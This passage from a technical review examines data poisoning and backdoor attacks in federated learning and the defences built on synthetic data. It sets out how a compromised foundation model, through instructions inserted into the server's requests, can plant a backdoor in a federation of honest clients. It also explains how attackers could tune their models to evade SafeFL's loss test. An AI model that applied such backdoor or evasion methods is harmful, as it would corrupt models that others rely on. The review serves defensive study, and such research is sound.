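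A trigger that the attacker optimises using the shared model is harder to defend against. Dao and colleagues found that one such trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. With poisoning, the attack succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging and at least 61% of the time under all seven robust rules they tested. Because the trigger exploits weaknesses that honest training left in the model, training on generated triggers might help. But FLIP was built for fixed patches, and Zhang and colleagues left more complex triggers for future work.

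Later defences build on the same idea. *FedBAP* (2025) has clients train on generated perturbations so that the model depends less on backdoor triggers, and reports better results than existing defences. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) combines adversarial training with repairs to the model on each client. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, this lowered backdoor success more than LFighter, FLAME and a third defence, whether data was spread evenly or unevenly across clients. Both datasets contain small greyscale images, so the method still needs testing on harder tasks.

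### Mixing examples together

Strong augmentation changes existing examples so heavily that the result is partly synthetic. A common method is mixup, which blends two images and their labels:

$$\hat x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \hat y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a picture might be 70% dog and 30% cat, with a label divided in the same way.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tested data augmentation methods in ordinary training on a single dataset. Of the methods that preserved accuracy, mixup worked best against targeted attacks with optimised poisoned images. The tests included attackers who had adapted to the augmentation. Blending four images gave more protection but lowered accuracy. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) explains the underlying hypothesis that a poisoned example loses its effect when it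 is blended with others that are probably clean.

In decentralised learning, mixup can provide this protection only on devices that hold poisoned examples, because an honest client that blends its own clean pictures doesn't affect the poisoned ones on other devices. Mixup could still work against data poisoning if it were part of the official training software, because an attacker who can only alter files couldn't switch it off. It would help most on a device where only a few pictures are poisoned, since a device with only poisoned pictures has no clean ones to blend them with.

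The server's averaging also dilutes poisoned data to some extent, by blending updates instead of images. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites work that found this dilution makes poisoning with false labels largely ineffective in some federated systems.

### Larger gains when nobody attacks

Most research on synthetic data for honest clients aims to fill gaps in non-IID data when there is no attacker. The gains can be much larger than in Mai's thesis. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model-Based Data Synthesis Aided Federated Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied clients whose data was uneven and who had labels for only 10% of their images. The shared model first guesses labels for the other images, and a filter removes some of the less reliable guesses. The clients then jointly train a diffusion model on the labelled images, and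 each uses it to generate images of the classes it lacks.

| Synthetic images per labelled real image | CIFAR-10 accuracy without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | – |
| 1 | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| 9 | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 51.4% | 57.5% |

With the filter, the first synthetic image per labelled one added 9.3 points, and the next 99 together added only 9.8. A comparison model, apparently trained with correct labels for all the real images, reached 63.0%, so nine more labelled real images helped more than 100 synthetic ones. With 100 synthetic images per labelled one, removing unreliable labels before training the generator added 6.1 points.

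Better-balanced data could also help a robust aggregation rule. But these experiments had no malicious clients, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain under attack.

### When generated data does not fit the task

A model trained on generated examples may learn features that don't carry over to real ones. In *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), clients trained on GAN images to conceal their real ones. The resulting model was roughly 20% less accurate on real images than one trained on real images. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the features the GAN learned to reproduce and those the classifier needed, and proposes blending generated and real images with mixup to improve accuracy.

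This loss came from replacing real data, whereas Mai and Wang and colleagues added synthetic data to the real data. Adding unsuitable data may do less harm, but it still takes up part of the training. Wang and colleagues argue that large pretrained generators often fit poorly with the data on particular clients, so they trained their own generator within the federation.

A mismatch could also lead a robust rule to discard honest clients. If only clients with few real examples use a generator, its style may make their updates differ from the rest.

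### Repeated training on generated data

Errors can also build up when each new generator trains on the previous one's output, a problem called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned each version of a language model on text from the previous version, and the models became worse at predicting real text. Keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the decline.

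The simplest example is a generator that estimates the mean and variance of $n$ numbers and then draws $n$ new numbers from a normal distribution with those values. If each generation sees only the previous one's output and uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

$$\sigma_t^2=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

The variance halves after about 69 generations with 100 numbers, but after about three with five. Rare values disappear first, and a client with only a few pictures per class may lose them very quickly.

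Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They analysed linear regression with the same number of new examples in each generation. If each generation replaces the data, the expected error of the tenth model is ten times that of the first. If all earlier data is kept, the error is at most

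$$1+\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\dots+\frac1{10^2}\approx1.55$$

times that of the first model, and it never exceeds about 1.64 times however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models and image generators also showed that keeping the earlier data prevented the decline.

The two results are compatible, and the risk to a device depends on whether it keeps its real data. Neither Mai nor Wang and colleagues created a loop, because the generators trained before the classifier used their output. A loop would arise if devices stored generated pictures among the real ones and later trained a new generator on everything. A phone that regularly deletes old photographs is more at risk than a hospital that archives its scans, because the hospital would still have the originals.

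Keeping all the data also preserves anything an attacker has added. The bound of 1.64 assumes that the original data is sound and that later errors come only from random noise, so it does not apply to a generator that has learned false labels.

### Malicious clients can poison a shared generator

When clients train a generator together, a malicious client can corrupt it much as it could corrupt a classifier. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) studies this for GANs that generate images for a given label. If some clients relabel dogs as cats, honest clients that later request cats from the generator may receive dogs and unknowingly spread the attacker's false labels.

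The paper argues that the usual test of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, is insensitive to such an attack. A separate network converts each image into a list of features, and the distance compares the features of real images (with mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$) with those of generated ones:

$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

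The formula doesn't include labels. If a generator produces perfect dogs when asked for cats and perfect cats when asked for dogs, the combined set of images is unchanged, and so is the score. To detect the swap, someone has to check each image against its label, by eye or with a classifier that the same attackers haven't influenced.

### A backdoor without a malicious client

The generator can also come from outside the federation. Some systems use a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, such as GPT-4 or Stable Diffusion. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, examine a system in which the server obtains synthetic images this way. They build on earlier papers by Xi Li and other co-authors that described how a compromised foundation model can plant a backdoor even if every client is honest:

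1. The attacker gains access to the server's requests to the foundation model and inserts instructions that describe a trigger and a target class.
2. The foundation model returns a dataset in which some images carry the trigger and the target label. The rest are normal.
3. Clients train on their own clean data and send their models to the server.
4. The server uses the synthetic images to combine what the clients' models have learned into one global model, which picks up the backdoor.
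5. The server sends this model to every client, and the next round starts from it.

In the fourth step, the server uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate the answers of others on a shared set of images. Distillation alone doesn't fully explain how the backdoor gets in. If the clients' models were never trained on images with the trigger, they should mostly classify such images correctly, and imitating them should teach the global model the right answers. The false labels must therefore enter elsewhere, for example if the server first trains the global model on the synthetic dataset. Bi and Li mention such pretraining as one possible route but refer readers to earlier papers for how the models are combined. Once the global model has the backdoor, the clients' models start from that global model, and their answers can pass the backdoor on.

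Defences that compare clients can't detect this attack, because all clients receive the same backdoored model and none stands out. Bi and Li tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using GPT-4 to write the prompts and DALL-E to generate 10,000 images for each dataset. In each round, either all ten clients trained or ten out of 100 did. A fifth of the synthetic images in every class except the target carried the trigger and the false label.

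The table shows some of the attack success rates when all clients used the same type of network. Pruning removes the least active parts of the network. The last column shows Bi and Li's own defence.

| Images | Clients | Data | No defence | Krum | Pruning | Activation limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Even | 92.7% | 93.4% | 84.8% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Uneven | 90.4% | 83.7% | 63.0% | 19.2% |
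| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Uneven | 92.9% | 92.7% | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | Even | 89.0% | 87.1% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | Uneven | 81.6% | 79.2% | 64.9% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Uneven | 89.2% | 79.6% | 64.8% | 8.9% |

Without a defence, the attack's success rate was between 81.6% and 96.4% across all 16 configurations. Bi and Li write that it exceeded 90% in every case, but it did so in ten. None of the seven existing defences they tested, including Krum, stopped the attack.

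The experiments are stronger evidence for the later steps of the attack than for the first two. Bi and Li set the share of triggered images to exactly 20%, which suggests that they added the trigger to finished images instead of prompting DALL-E to draw it. A text-to-image generator may not reliably reproduce a precise pixel pattern. An attacker who can alter the finished dataset avoids this problem, but has already broken into the server's data and so doesn't need to compromise a foundation model.

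### Limiting the activations

Bi and Li base their defence on an observation from earlier research that triggers tend to produce unusually large activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. They set an upper limit for each activation in selected layers. If a layer produces the values $v$ and the limits are $z$, the next layer receives

$$\tau(v)=\min(v,z)$$

for each value separately. An activation of 3 passes unchanged under a limit of 5, and an activation of 40 becomes 5.

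The server has no real images, so it adjusts the limits on the synthetic ones, although these may be poisoned. It minimises

$$\sum_{x,c}\big[\bar G_c(x;Z)-G_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_l\lVert z_l\rVert_2$$

Here $G_c(x)$ is the original model's score for class $c$, and $\bar G_c(x;Z)$ is its score under the limits $Z$. The first term keeps the two scores similar, and the second lowers the limits. After each adjustment, the server checks how far accuracy on the synthetic images has fallen. If the drop is less than an allowed amount, it raises $\lambda$ to tighten the limits; otherwise, it lowers $\lambda$.

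The defence reduced the attack's success rate to between 2.5% and 23.1% across the 16 configurations and lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the remaining success rate was four times as high with uneven data as with even data, although Bi and Li conclude that uneven data makes no significant difference. They don't report how often a model without the backdoor assigns triggered images to the target class, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 20% or so is due to the backdoor.

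The limits were less effective against ordinary backdoors that two of ten clients planted through their own data. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors' success rates fell from 60–97% to 22–41%, and accuracy fell by up to 6.8 points. Leaving the limits on when there was no attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

It is somewhat surprising that the defence works so well, because the first term pushes the limited model to give the same answers as the original on all synthetic images, including those that trigger the backdoor. On these images, which make up 18% of the CIFAR-10 set, the term favours keeping the backdoor. Presumably, the pressure to lower the limits outweighs this effect because the backdoor depends on a few very large activations. A larger share of poisoned images, or a trigger that works through many moderate activations, could weaken the defence. Bi and Li tested only one share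 and one type of trigger for this attack.

The server keeps the limits secret until training ends, so that malicious clients can't adapt their updates to them. The limits don't change the model's parameters, so they suppress the backdoor without removing it. Anyone who receives the finished model must keep the limits in place, and further training could make them ineffective.

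## Experiments in which the server tests updates on synthetic data

A server can also use synthetic examples to test the clients' models before combining them. It scores every model on the same examples and leaves out those with suspicious scores. Robust aggregation rules compare the clients' parameters with one another, whereas this method tests the models' predictions. A model that has learned to label dogs as cats should do badly on pictures of dogs, even if its parameters look ordinary.

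Clients' data stays on their devices, so the server has nothing to test updates on. The defences in this section differ mainly in where they get their test examples, and that source also determines which attacks they fail to stop.

### From real test data to generated data

Many of these defences are based on FLTrust, which was introduced in 2021. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a method for a server that has a small dataset resembling the clients' data. The server trains its own reference model on this dataset and accepts a client whose update points in broadly the same direction as the server's. Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (3, 1). A client that sends (1, 2) passes because the dot product, $3\times1+1\times2=5$, is positive, while one that sends (−2, 1) fails because $3\times(-2)+1\times1=-5$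 is negative.

Dou and colleagues object that a server can hardly collect data that resembles the clients' without knowing what they have. MCD, the defence against VagueGAN, has a similar problem, since it needs at least one certainly honest client. FLTrust also did poorly in some of Dou and colleagues' tests. When 30% of clients planted a backdoor on CIFAR-10 and enlarged their updates, the final model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 81% without an attack, and the backdoor worked 45% of the time.

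A server that generates its test data with a GAN may still need real data. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that PDGAN, an earlier defence of this kind by Zhao and colleagues, depended on an outside dataset. They instead propose a generator that learns from the shared model alone.

### A generator that learns from the shared model

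Zafar and colleagues' generator $G$ receives random noise $z$ and a label $y$, and produces an image. The shared model, with its parameters $w_t$ held fixed, then classifies the image. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[\ell\big(D_{w_t}(G(z\mid y)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{w_t}$ is the shared model and $\ell$ is its loss, which is small when the model gives the image the requested label. This step uses no real images and has no second network that learns to reject fakes, so it has little in common with a standard GAN. An image that looks like a smear to a person works as well as a photograph of a dog if the shared model classifies it as a dog.

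Zafar and colleagues say that the images lie along the boundaries between classes, where poisoning shows most clearly. But the loss is lowest for images that the model classifies very confidently, and those usually lie far from a boundary. Zafar and colleagues' illustration with two-dimensional points does show generated data spread widely over each class's region.

In every round, the server trains the generator against the latest shared model, creates the same number of images for each class and measures each client's accuracy or loss on them. Zafar and colleagues tested three rules for deciding which clients to keep:

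- The fixed rule accepts clients that score above a constant threshold.
- The adaptive rule accepts clients that score above the round's average.
- The clustering rule divides the scores into two groups and accepts the group that contains the best client.

The experiments ran for 200 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients training in each. All four attacks involved model poisoning. Depending on the attack, malicious clients added the same random noise to their updates, reversed and enlarged their updates, flipped all their labels and enlarged the resulting updates fourfold, or sent updates pointing against the average of the honest clients' updates. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the data was spread almost evenly and 30% of clients were malicious.

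| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Reversed updates | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 88% | 11% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 88% | 13% | 83% | 72% | 10% |
| Generator, fixed | 56% | 56% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| Generator, adaptive | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Generator, clustering | 88% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The adaptive and clustering rules lost almost no accuracy under attacks that ruined the plain mean. The fixed rule failed because its threshold was too high for CIFAR-10, so it rejected 97% of honest updates. Its accuracy was just as poor without an attack.

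The adaptive rule wrongly rejects more honest updates when there are fewer attackers. Suppose seven honest clients score 85, 86, 87, 88, 89, 90 and 91, and three attackers score 10 each. The average is 64.6, so every honest client passes. Without the attackers, the average is 88 and only three honest clients pass. Zafar and colleagues measured the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the rule rejected 4% of honest updates when 30% of clients were attackers and 40% when there were no attackers. Accuracy hardly fell, because the clients' data was so similar that the accepted updates could stand in for the rejected ones.

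### When the filter keeps the model from learning

Rejecting honest clients lowers accuracy much more when their data differs. Zafar and colleagues trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST without any attackers. In the setting with the most uneven data, the plain mean reached 85% accuracy, while the adaptive and clustering rules both ended at 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

The clustering rule nevertheless reached 83% accuracy in the same setting when 20% or 30% of clients sent updates that opposed the honest average. Attackers shouldn't make a defence more accurate, so chance events early in training probably determine whether the model learns anything.

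A feedback loop could explain such failures. The shared model starts with random parameters, so the labels of the first synthetic images are arbitrary. The clients that score best on these images then determine the next shared model, which determines the next images. If the model begins to favour one or two classes, clients that share this bias may score best and reinforce it. Zafar and colleagues don't explain the failure, and they conclude that their defences keep high accuracy at every level of unevenness.

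The other results with very uneven data are mixed. When 30% of clients flipped labels on handwritten digits, the adaptive and clustering rules both reached only 11% accuracy, while the median reached 96%. But on CIFAR-10, when 30% of clients were malicious, the adaptive rule was more accurate than every established rule against all four attacks. Under random noise, for example, it reached 67%, while no established rule exceeded 12%. The filter can be very useful with uneven data, but an operator can't count on it without first testing it on the task.

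### Reconstructing examples from earlier models

Dou and colleagues' defence, SafeFL, uses dataset distillation to work out examples from the way the shared model changed during training. On CIFAR-10, the procedure goes as follows:

1. For the first 25 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages only the largest group and saves each resulting shared model.
2. It picks one of these saved models at random, $w^{\alpha}$, and the one from 15 rounds later, $w^{\alpha+15}$.
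3. It trains a copy of the earlier model for 15 steps on 100 synthetic examples, which gives the parameters $\hat w$.
4. It adjusts the pixels and labels of the synthetic examples to reduce $\lVert\hat w-w^{\alpha+15}\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the copy and the later model.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has adjusted the examples 5,000 times.

If training on the finished examples changes the model in the same way as 15 rounds of training on the clients' data did, the examples must contain some of the same information. The server creates the examples once, then calculates the loss of each client's model on them in later rounds. Malicious models should have higher losses.

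SafeFL has two variants. SafeFL-ML flags every client whose loss is above the median. SafeFL-CL clusters the clients by loss and flags every client outside the largest cluster.

### What the median variant can achieve

The median variant always flags about half of the clients, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the synthetic data ranks them perfectly, so that they have the ten highest losses. The server flags the 50 clients above the median, which include all ten attackers and 40 honest clients. It has then judged 60 of the 100 clients correctly. In general, if a share $f$ of clients is malicious and $f$ is at most one half, the highest possible detection accuracy is

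$$\tfrac12+f$$

Detection accuracy is the share of all clients that the defence classifies correctly. The table compares this limit with the results that Dou and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Each range covers three attacks: one on the trimmed mean, a backdoor with enlarged updates, and a backdoor whose trigger the attackers split among themselves.

| Malicious clients | Limit for the median variant | Reported for the median variant | Reported for the clustering variant |
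|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 93–97% | 97–99% |
| 20% | 70% | 94–97% | 97–100% |
| 30% | 80% | 90–94% | 100% |
| 40% | 90% | 95–99% | 97–100% |

Every figure for the median variant is higher than the variant's own rule allows. The first 25 of the 1,500 rounds use a different method, but that is too few to explain the difference. The variant's weighting formula is another sign that the experiments didn't follow the published description. It gives more weight to accepted models with lower losses, but it divides by a total that includes the rejected clients, so the weights add up to less than one. This would shrink the model's parameters in every round.

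The published rates for wrongly flagged honest clients and missed attackers also appear to be swapped. In one test with 30% attackers on STL-10, another set of photographs, Dou and colleagues report that an older defence, FLDetector, flagged all honest clients and missed no attackers, with a detection accuracy of 70%. Flagging every client would give an accuracy of 30%, while flagging none would give the reported 70%. Swapping the two rates also makes other results in the comparison consistent.

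The clustering variant has no limit of this kind, because it can accept every client when all the losses are similar. But its success depends on the clustering method. When Dou and colleagues used a different one, detection accuracy against the attack on the trimmed mean fell from 100% to 70%, which a defence that never flags anyone would also score with 30% attackers.

The final model's accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how detections are counted. On CIFAR-10, SafeFL's clustering variant reached 84% accuracy without an attack and 79% to 83% under five of the six main attacks with 30% malicious clients. Four of these attacks included a backdoor, which worked 3% to 5% of the time. When some attackers targeted the trimmed mean and others planted a divided backdoor, the clustering variant reached 83% and the median aggregation rule 22%.

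Dou and colleagues also tested ordinary label flipping and report that the clustering variant classified every client correctly under this attack. That result matters for data poisoning because most of their other attacks rewrite the updates directly rather than altering the training data.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, a comparison from September 2026, ranks SafeFL as its weakest baseline. Such a ranking depends heavily on which variant of SafeFL is tested. With few attackers, the median variant has to discard almost half of the honest clients, however good its synthetic data is. A poor result for that variant would be weak evidence about the clustering variant.

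### Images from an outside generator

In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues take their defence's test data from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained outside the federation. For CIFAR-10, they generated 14,523 images of the ten classes. A second set contained 20,475 images of 525 bird species, or 39 per species. They asked for exaggerated, artistic images with bold brushstrokes instead of realistic photographs because they expected malicious models to respond less predictably to unusual pictures.

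The score doesn't use the images' labels. It measures how uncertain each model is, using the entropy of its predictions. If a model gives class $k$ the probability $P_k$, the entropy for one image is

$$H=-\sum_k P_k\ln P_k$$

A model that is 90% sure of one class and gives two others 5% each has an entropy of 0.39. If it gave each of the three classes a probability of one third, the entropy would be 1.10. The server averages each client model's entropy over the test images, discards the models with the lowest 30% and highest 30% of scores, and combines the rest.

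Entropy is a reasonable test for attacks that make the model less certain, but a poor one for label flipping, because a model that is 90% sure a dog is a cat has the same entropy as one that is 90% sure it is a dog. Alharbi and colleagues generated images with known classes, so the server could also compare the model's predictions with those classes, but their rule doesn't do this. They tested two attacks that manipulate updates and three backdoor attacks, but did not test label flipping.

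Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. In the backdoor attacks, each malicious client put triggers in half of its data. They report an 80% reduction in backdoor success and up to 35% higher detection of manipulated updates than with other defences. They ran each experiment five times, so random variation is a less likely explanation for the results than in most of the studies described so far.

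In the CIFAR-10 tests, real images on the server gave only slightly higher accuracy than synthetic ones. Stable Diffusion images therefore appear to be a workable substitute for real test data, at least for common objects such as cats and lorries.

### Who falls in the middle

Rejecting both ends of the range excludes about 60% of clients in every round, even if every client is honest. Alharbi and colleagues guarantee that the share of honest clients rejected will stay below a chosen limit, but they set that limit at 60%.

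The rule can also let attackers through, even when entropy perfectly separates their models from honest ones. According to Alharbi and colleagues, backdoors and one of the two other attacks raise a model's entropy. Suppose that 12 of the 30 clients are malicious and their models all have higher entropy than any honest client's. The server rejects the nine models with the lowest entropy, all from honest clients, and the nine with the highest, all from attackers. It catches only 75% of the attackers, and the 12 models it combines include the other three attackers' models.

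The outcome is worse with 18 attackers, because the middle 12 would contain nine attackers and three honest clients, raising the attackers' share from 60% to 75%. The strong results at 60% are therefore surprising, since the rule can protect a federation with so many attackers only if their scores are spread over both ends of the range.

As with SafeFL's median variant, some reported detection rates are better than the rule permits. Alharbi and colleagues report that when 40% of clients were malicious, the server caught all of them and wrongly rejected 17% of honest clients. But the rule they describe rejects 18 of 30 clients. If it catches all 12 malicious clients, it must also reject six of the 18 honest ones, or 33%. The server in the experiments must therefore have rejected fewer clients than the paper describes.

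A simpler rule that Alharbi and colleagues tested might be preferable when client data is only moderately uneven. It accepts clients whose scores are within half a standard deviation of the median, so the number it rejects can vary. This rule caught 93% of attackers and wrongly rejected 6% of honest clients. With more uneven data, it caught 67% of attackers and wrongly rejected 18% of honest clients.

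An honest client that the server rejects once may also be rejected again. In the basic version of SD-CSFL, a rejected client doesn't receive the next shared model and continues training its old one, so its model may differ even more from the others in the following round. Alharbi and colleagues offer an alternative in which the server sends these clients the shared model with a little noise added. This keeps them involved, but makes accuracy less steady and sometimes slightly raises the backdoor's success rate.

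### Whether generated tests add information

The source of the test data also affects what a defence can achieve in theory. Peng and colleagues' limit on robustness arises because the server can receive the same updates whether a minority with different labels is malicious or honest.

The filter from Zafar and colleagues can't get around such limits in general, though they state that it does. Its generator learns only from the shared model, which comes from the clients' updates, so if two cases produce the same updates, the generator will produce the same kind of images in both. The same applies to SafeFL, which reconstructs its examples from a series of shared models.

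If a server has correctly labelled images from a real dataset or an outside image generator, it can check whether the majority or the minority of clients labels a class, such as dogs, correctly. SD-CSFL has such images but loses much of this advantage because it ignores their labels.

Synthetic data generated only from the updates can still be useful. Two models may behave alike despite having very different parameters, or differ on one class despite having similar ones. Running them on examples can reveal this when measuring the distance between their parameters would not. But the server is still checking which clients agree with the current model, so the test is only as reliable as that model.

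### Test data from a poisoned source

If attackers influence the model that the test data comes from, the test may favour them. SafeFL tries to prevent this by averaging only the largest group of similar models during the first 25 rounds. This assumes that honest clients are in the majority and resemble one another, an assumption that makes other clustering defences unreliable with uneven data. If the grouping works badly, the attack also affects the synthetic data, but if it works well, the server could keep using it after round 25 and wouldn't need the synthetic data.

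SafeFL also never updates its examples, so an early mistake affects the remaining rounds. Zafar and colleagues' server trains its generator in every round, which lets the test follow the model as it improves, but a poisoned update that gets through will also influence the next test.

The clients also receive the shared models. In SafeFL's main experiments, every client trains in every round, so an attacker could save the first 25 models, construct examples similar to the server's, and train the malicious model to have a low loss on them. The examples wouldn't be identical to the server's, because the procedure involves random choices, but they might be similar enough for the attack to work. This attack would be a harder test of SafeFL than enlarged updates, which make a model behave oddly on almost any data.

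With an independent generator such as Stable Diffusion, the server depends on an outside supplier instead of the clients. Bi and Li's experiments show how poisoned images on the server can introduce a backdoor into a federation of honest clients. SD-CSFL uses its images only for scoring and never trains the shared model on them, so corrupted images could lead it to accept the wrong clients but couldn't plant a backdoor directly.

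In FedFG (2026), the clients supply the generators. This could give the server examples closer to the real data than any outside generator can produce. But it also lets malicious clients influence the test by supplying generators that attach false labels to good images, so the server has to decide which generators to trust before using them to evaluate the clients' models.

The data that SafeFL reconstructs may also reveal something about the clients' private examples. To reduce this risk, Dou and colleagues suggest that clients add random noise to their models before sending them. At the highest noise level they mention, the plain mean's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 70% without any attack. They report that SafeFL stayed close to 85%. This is hard to explain, because every client adds the noise and SafeFL still averages the clients' models.

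### Backdoors that the test data doesn't trigger

If none of the server's examples contains the backdoor's trigger, testing for wrong answers won't detect it. Zafar and colleagues did not test backdoors, leaving them for future work.

Alharbi and colleagues argue that a backdoor can be detected even without its trigger. A malicious client trains its model both to classify ordinary images correctly and to give the attacker's label to images with the trigger. The researchers expect these aims to conflict and make the model less certain about ordinary images. In their examples, backdoored models did have higher entropy than models from honest clients.

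This conflict should be weaker when the attacker poisons less data. Alharbi and colleagues' malicious clients put triggers in half of their images, but Syros and colleagues reported a working backdoor in peer-to-peer learning from about eight images on one device. Some triggers also need little training. Dao and colleagues found one that fooled an unpoisoned model up to 60% of the time, so a malicious client would have to change that model less than usual. SD-CSFL did well against a backdoor that adjusts its trigger to the shared model, but each attacker in that test also poisoned half of its data.

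SafeFL's results on backdoors need similar caution. In the scaling attack, the malicious clients enlarge their updates, which may raise their losses on images unrelated to the backdoor. Dou and colleagues did test subtler backdoors, including one with correct labels, and report that their method remained effective.

### Honest clients with rare data

Honest clients can fail the test because their data is unusual. A hospital that treats mostly children may send a model that does poorly on synthetic scans of adults, although the model contains information that no other client has. It may do worse on the test than a model from an attacker who changed only a few labels.

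In a simulation by Dou and colleagues, each client had only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. SafeFL's clustering variant classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly, depending on the attack. This is encouraging, but every client had equally few classes, so none stood out for that reason. A harder test would give most clients all ten classes and a few honest clients only one.

The SafeFL paper also checks whether the method makes the final model unfair, but the check hardly addresses this problem. CIFAR-10 has no information about people, so the paper divides its classes into odd-numbered and even-numbered groups and compares how the model treats them. These groups are unrelated to which clients hold rare data.

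Dou and colleagues describe 0.1, one of their two settings for this check, as extreme unevenness, but by their own definition it means that each client draws equally from all ten classes. The number is the probability that an image goes to the group of clients assigned to its class, and with ten groups, an even division gives 0.1.

The number of test examples limits how well the server can judge unusual clients. SafeFL uses 100 synthetic examples for every dataset, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, though each example's label can mix several classes. When Dou and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 150 in a CIFAR-10 test, the clustering variant's detection accuracy rose from 72% to 98%. A server could generate more examples with little computation and catch more attackers, but extra examples of common classes won't help it recognise a client whose knowledge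 the examples don't cover.

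## Recovery when the attack stops or the attackers are removed

A server often needs many rounds of updates to identify malicious clients. By then, the shared model includes their updates, and excluding the clients doesn't remove those updates. Further training on honest data may undo the damage. If it doesn't, whoever runs the system has to remove the attackers' past influence, either by training a new model without them or by using a method that takes less computation.

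### What honest training repairs by itself

In some of Tolpegin and colleagues' runs, label-flipping attackers took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds. The model recognised fewer examples of the targeted class during those rounds, but it usually soon caught up with a model trained without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to catch up. In other runs, the attackers took part only after round 75, and training ended before clean rounds could undo the harm. The final CIFAR-10 model's recall on the targeted class was then about 10% lower than without an attack.

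How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a word-prediction backdoor in the earliest rounds of training, the model soon lost it, but when they planted it near the end, the model kept it for a long time. Early in training, honest clients send large updates that overwrite the attacker's changes, whereas a nearly finished model changes little from round to round.

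Ordinary damage fades faster than a backdoor because training on honest examples corrects it. Suppose a model poisoned by label flipping gives a picture of a dog a probability of only 0.2 for "dog". An honest client with that picture sends a correction proportional to 0.8, the gap between 0.2 and 1, because of how the softmax gradient works. A backdoored model might give the same picture 0.99, so the correction is proportional to only 0.01, which fits the decay model's prediction that honest training barely affects a backdoor. Untargeted damage, like label flipping, causes errors on ordinary examples, which honest clients have in large numbers, so honest training corrects it too.

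Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, tested how much a backdoor fades without special treatment. They removed the malicious clients from federations of 5 to 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10, then let the honest clients train for ten more rounds. The backdoor weakened at first but remained stronger than in a model trained without the attackers. It faded more when the clients' data was uneven, which Romandini and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of honest updates. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the backdoor would eventually disappear. Even partial recovery can depend on keeping the attackers out. In Mai's speech experiment, the model recovered from label flipping only if the malicious client was absent from later rounds.

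### Retraining as the yardstick

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the attackers. If the server has found all of them, no malicious update reaches the new model. Researchers therefore judge less demanding methods by how close their results come to a retrained model. They call these methods federated unlearning, a term that also covers removing an honest client's influence at its request.

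Retraining makes every honest client repeat all its work, and some of them will have gone offline or deleted their data. Restoring an earlier saved model would be quicker, but the server seldom knows which round the attack began in.

### Estimating what honest clients would have sent

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, propose replaying the training on the server, with only occasional help from the clients. During the original training, the server has to save the shared model and every client's update from every round. Once it has identified the attackers, recovery goes as follows:

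1. The server discards the attackers' updates and returns to the original starting parameters.
2. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients train normally and send exact updates. The server compares these with the updates it saved from the same clients in the same rounds.
3. From the differences, it estimates how each client's update changes when the model's parameters change.
4. In later rounds, it takes each client's saved update and adjusts it to the new model, without contacting the client.
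5. Every tenth round, and in the last five rounds, it asks all remaining clients for exact updates. It also asks a single client whenever the estimate for that client contains an unusually large value.

The adjustment in step 4 uses the formula

$$g_t^i=\bar g_t^i+H_t^i\,(\hat w_t-\bar w_t)$$

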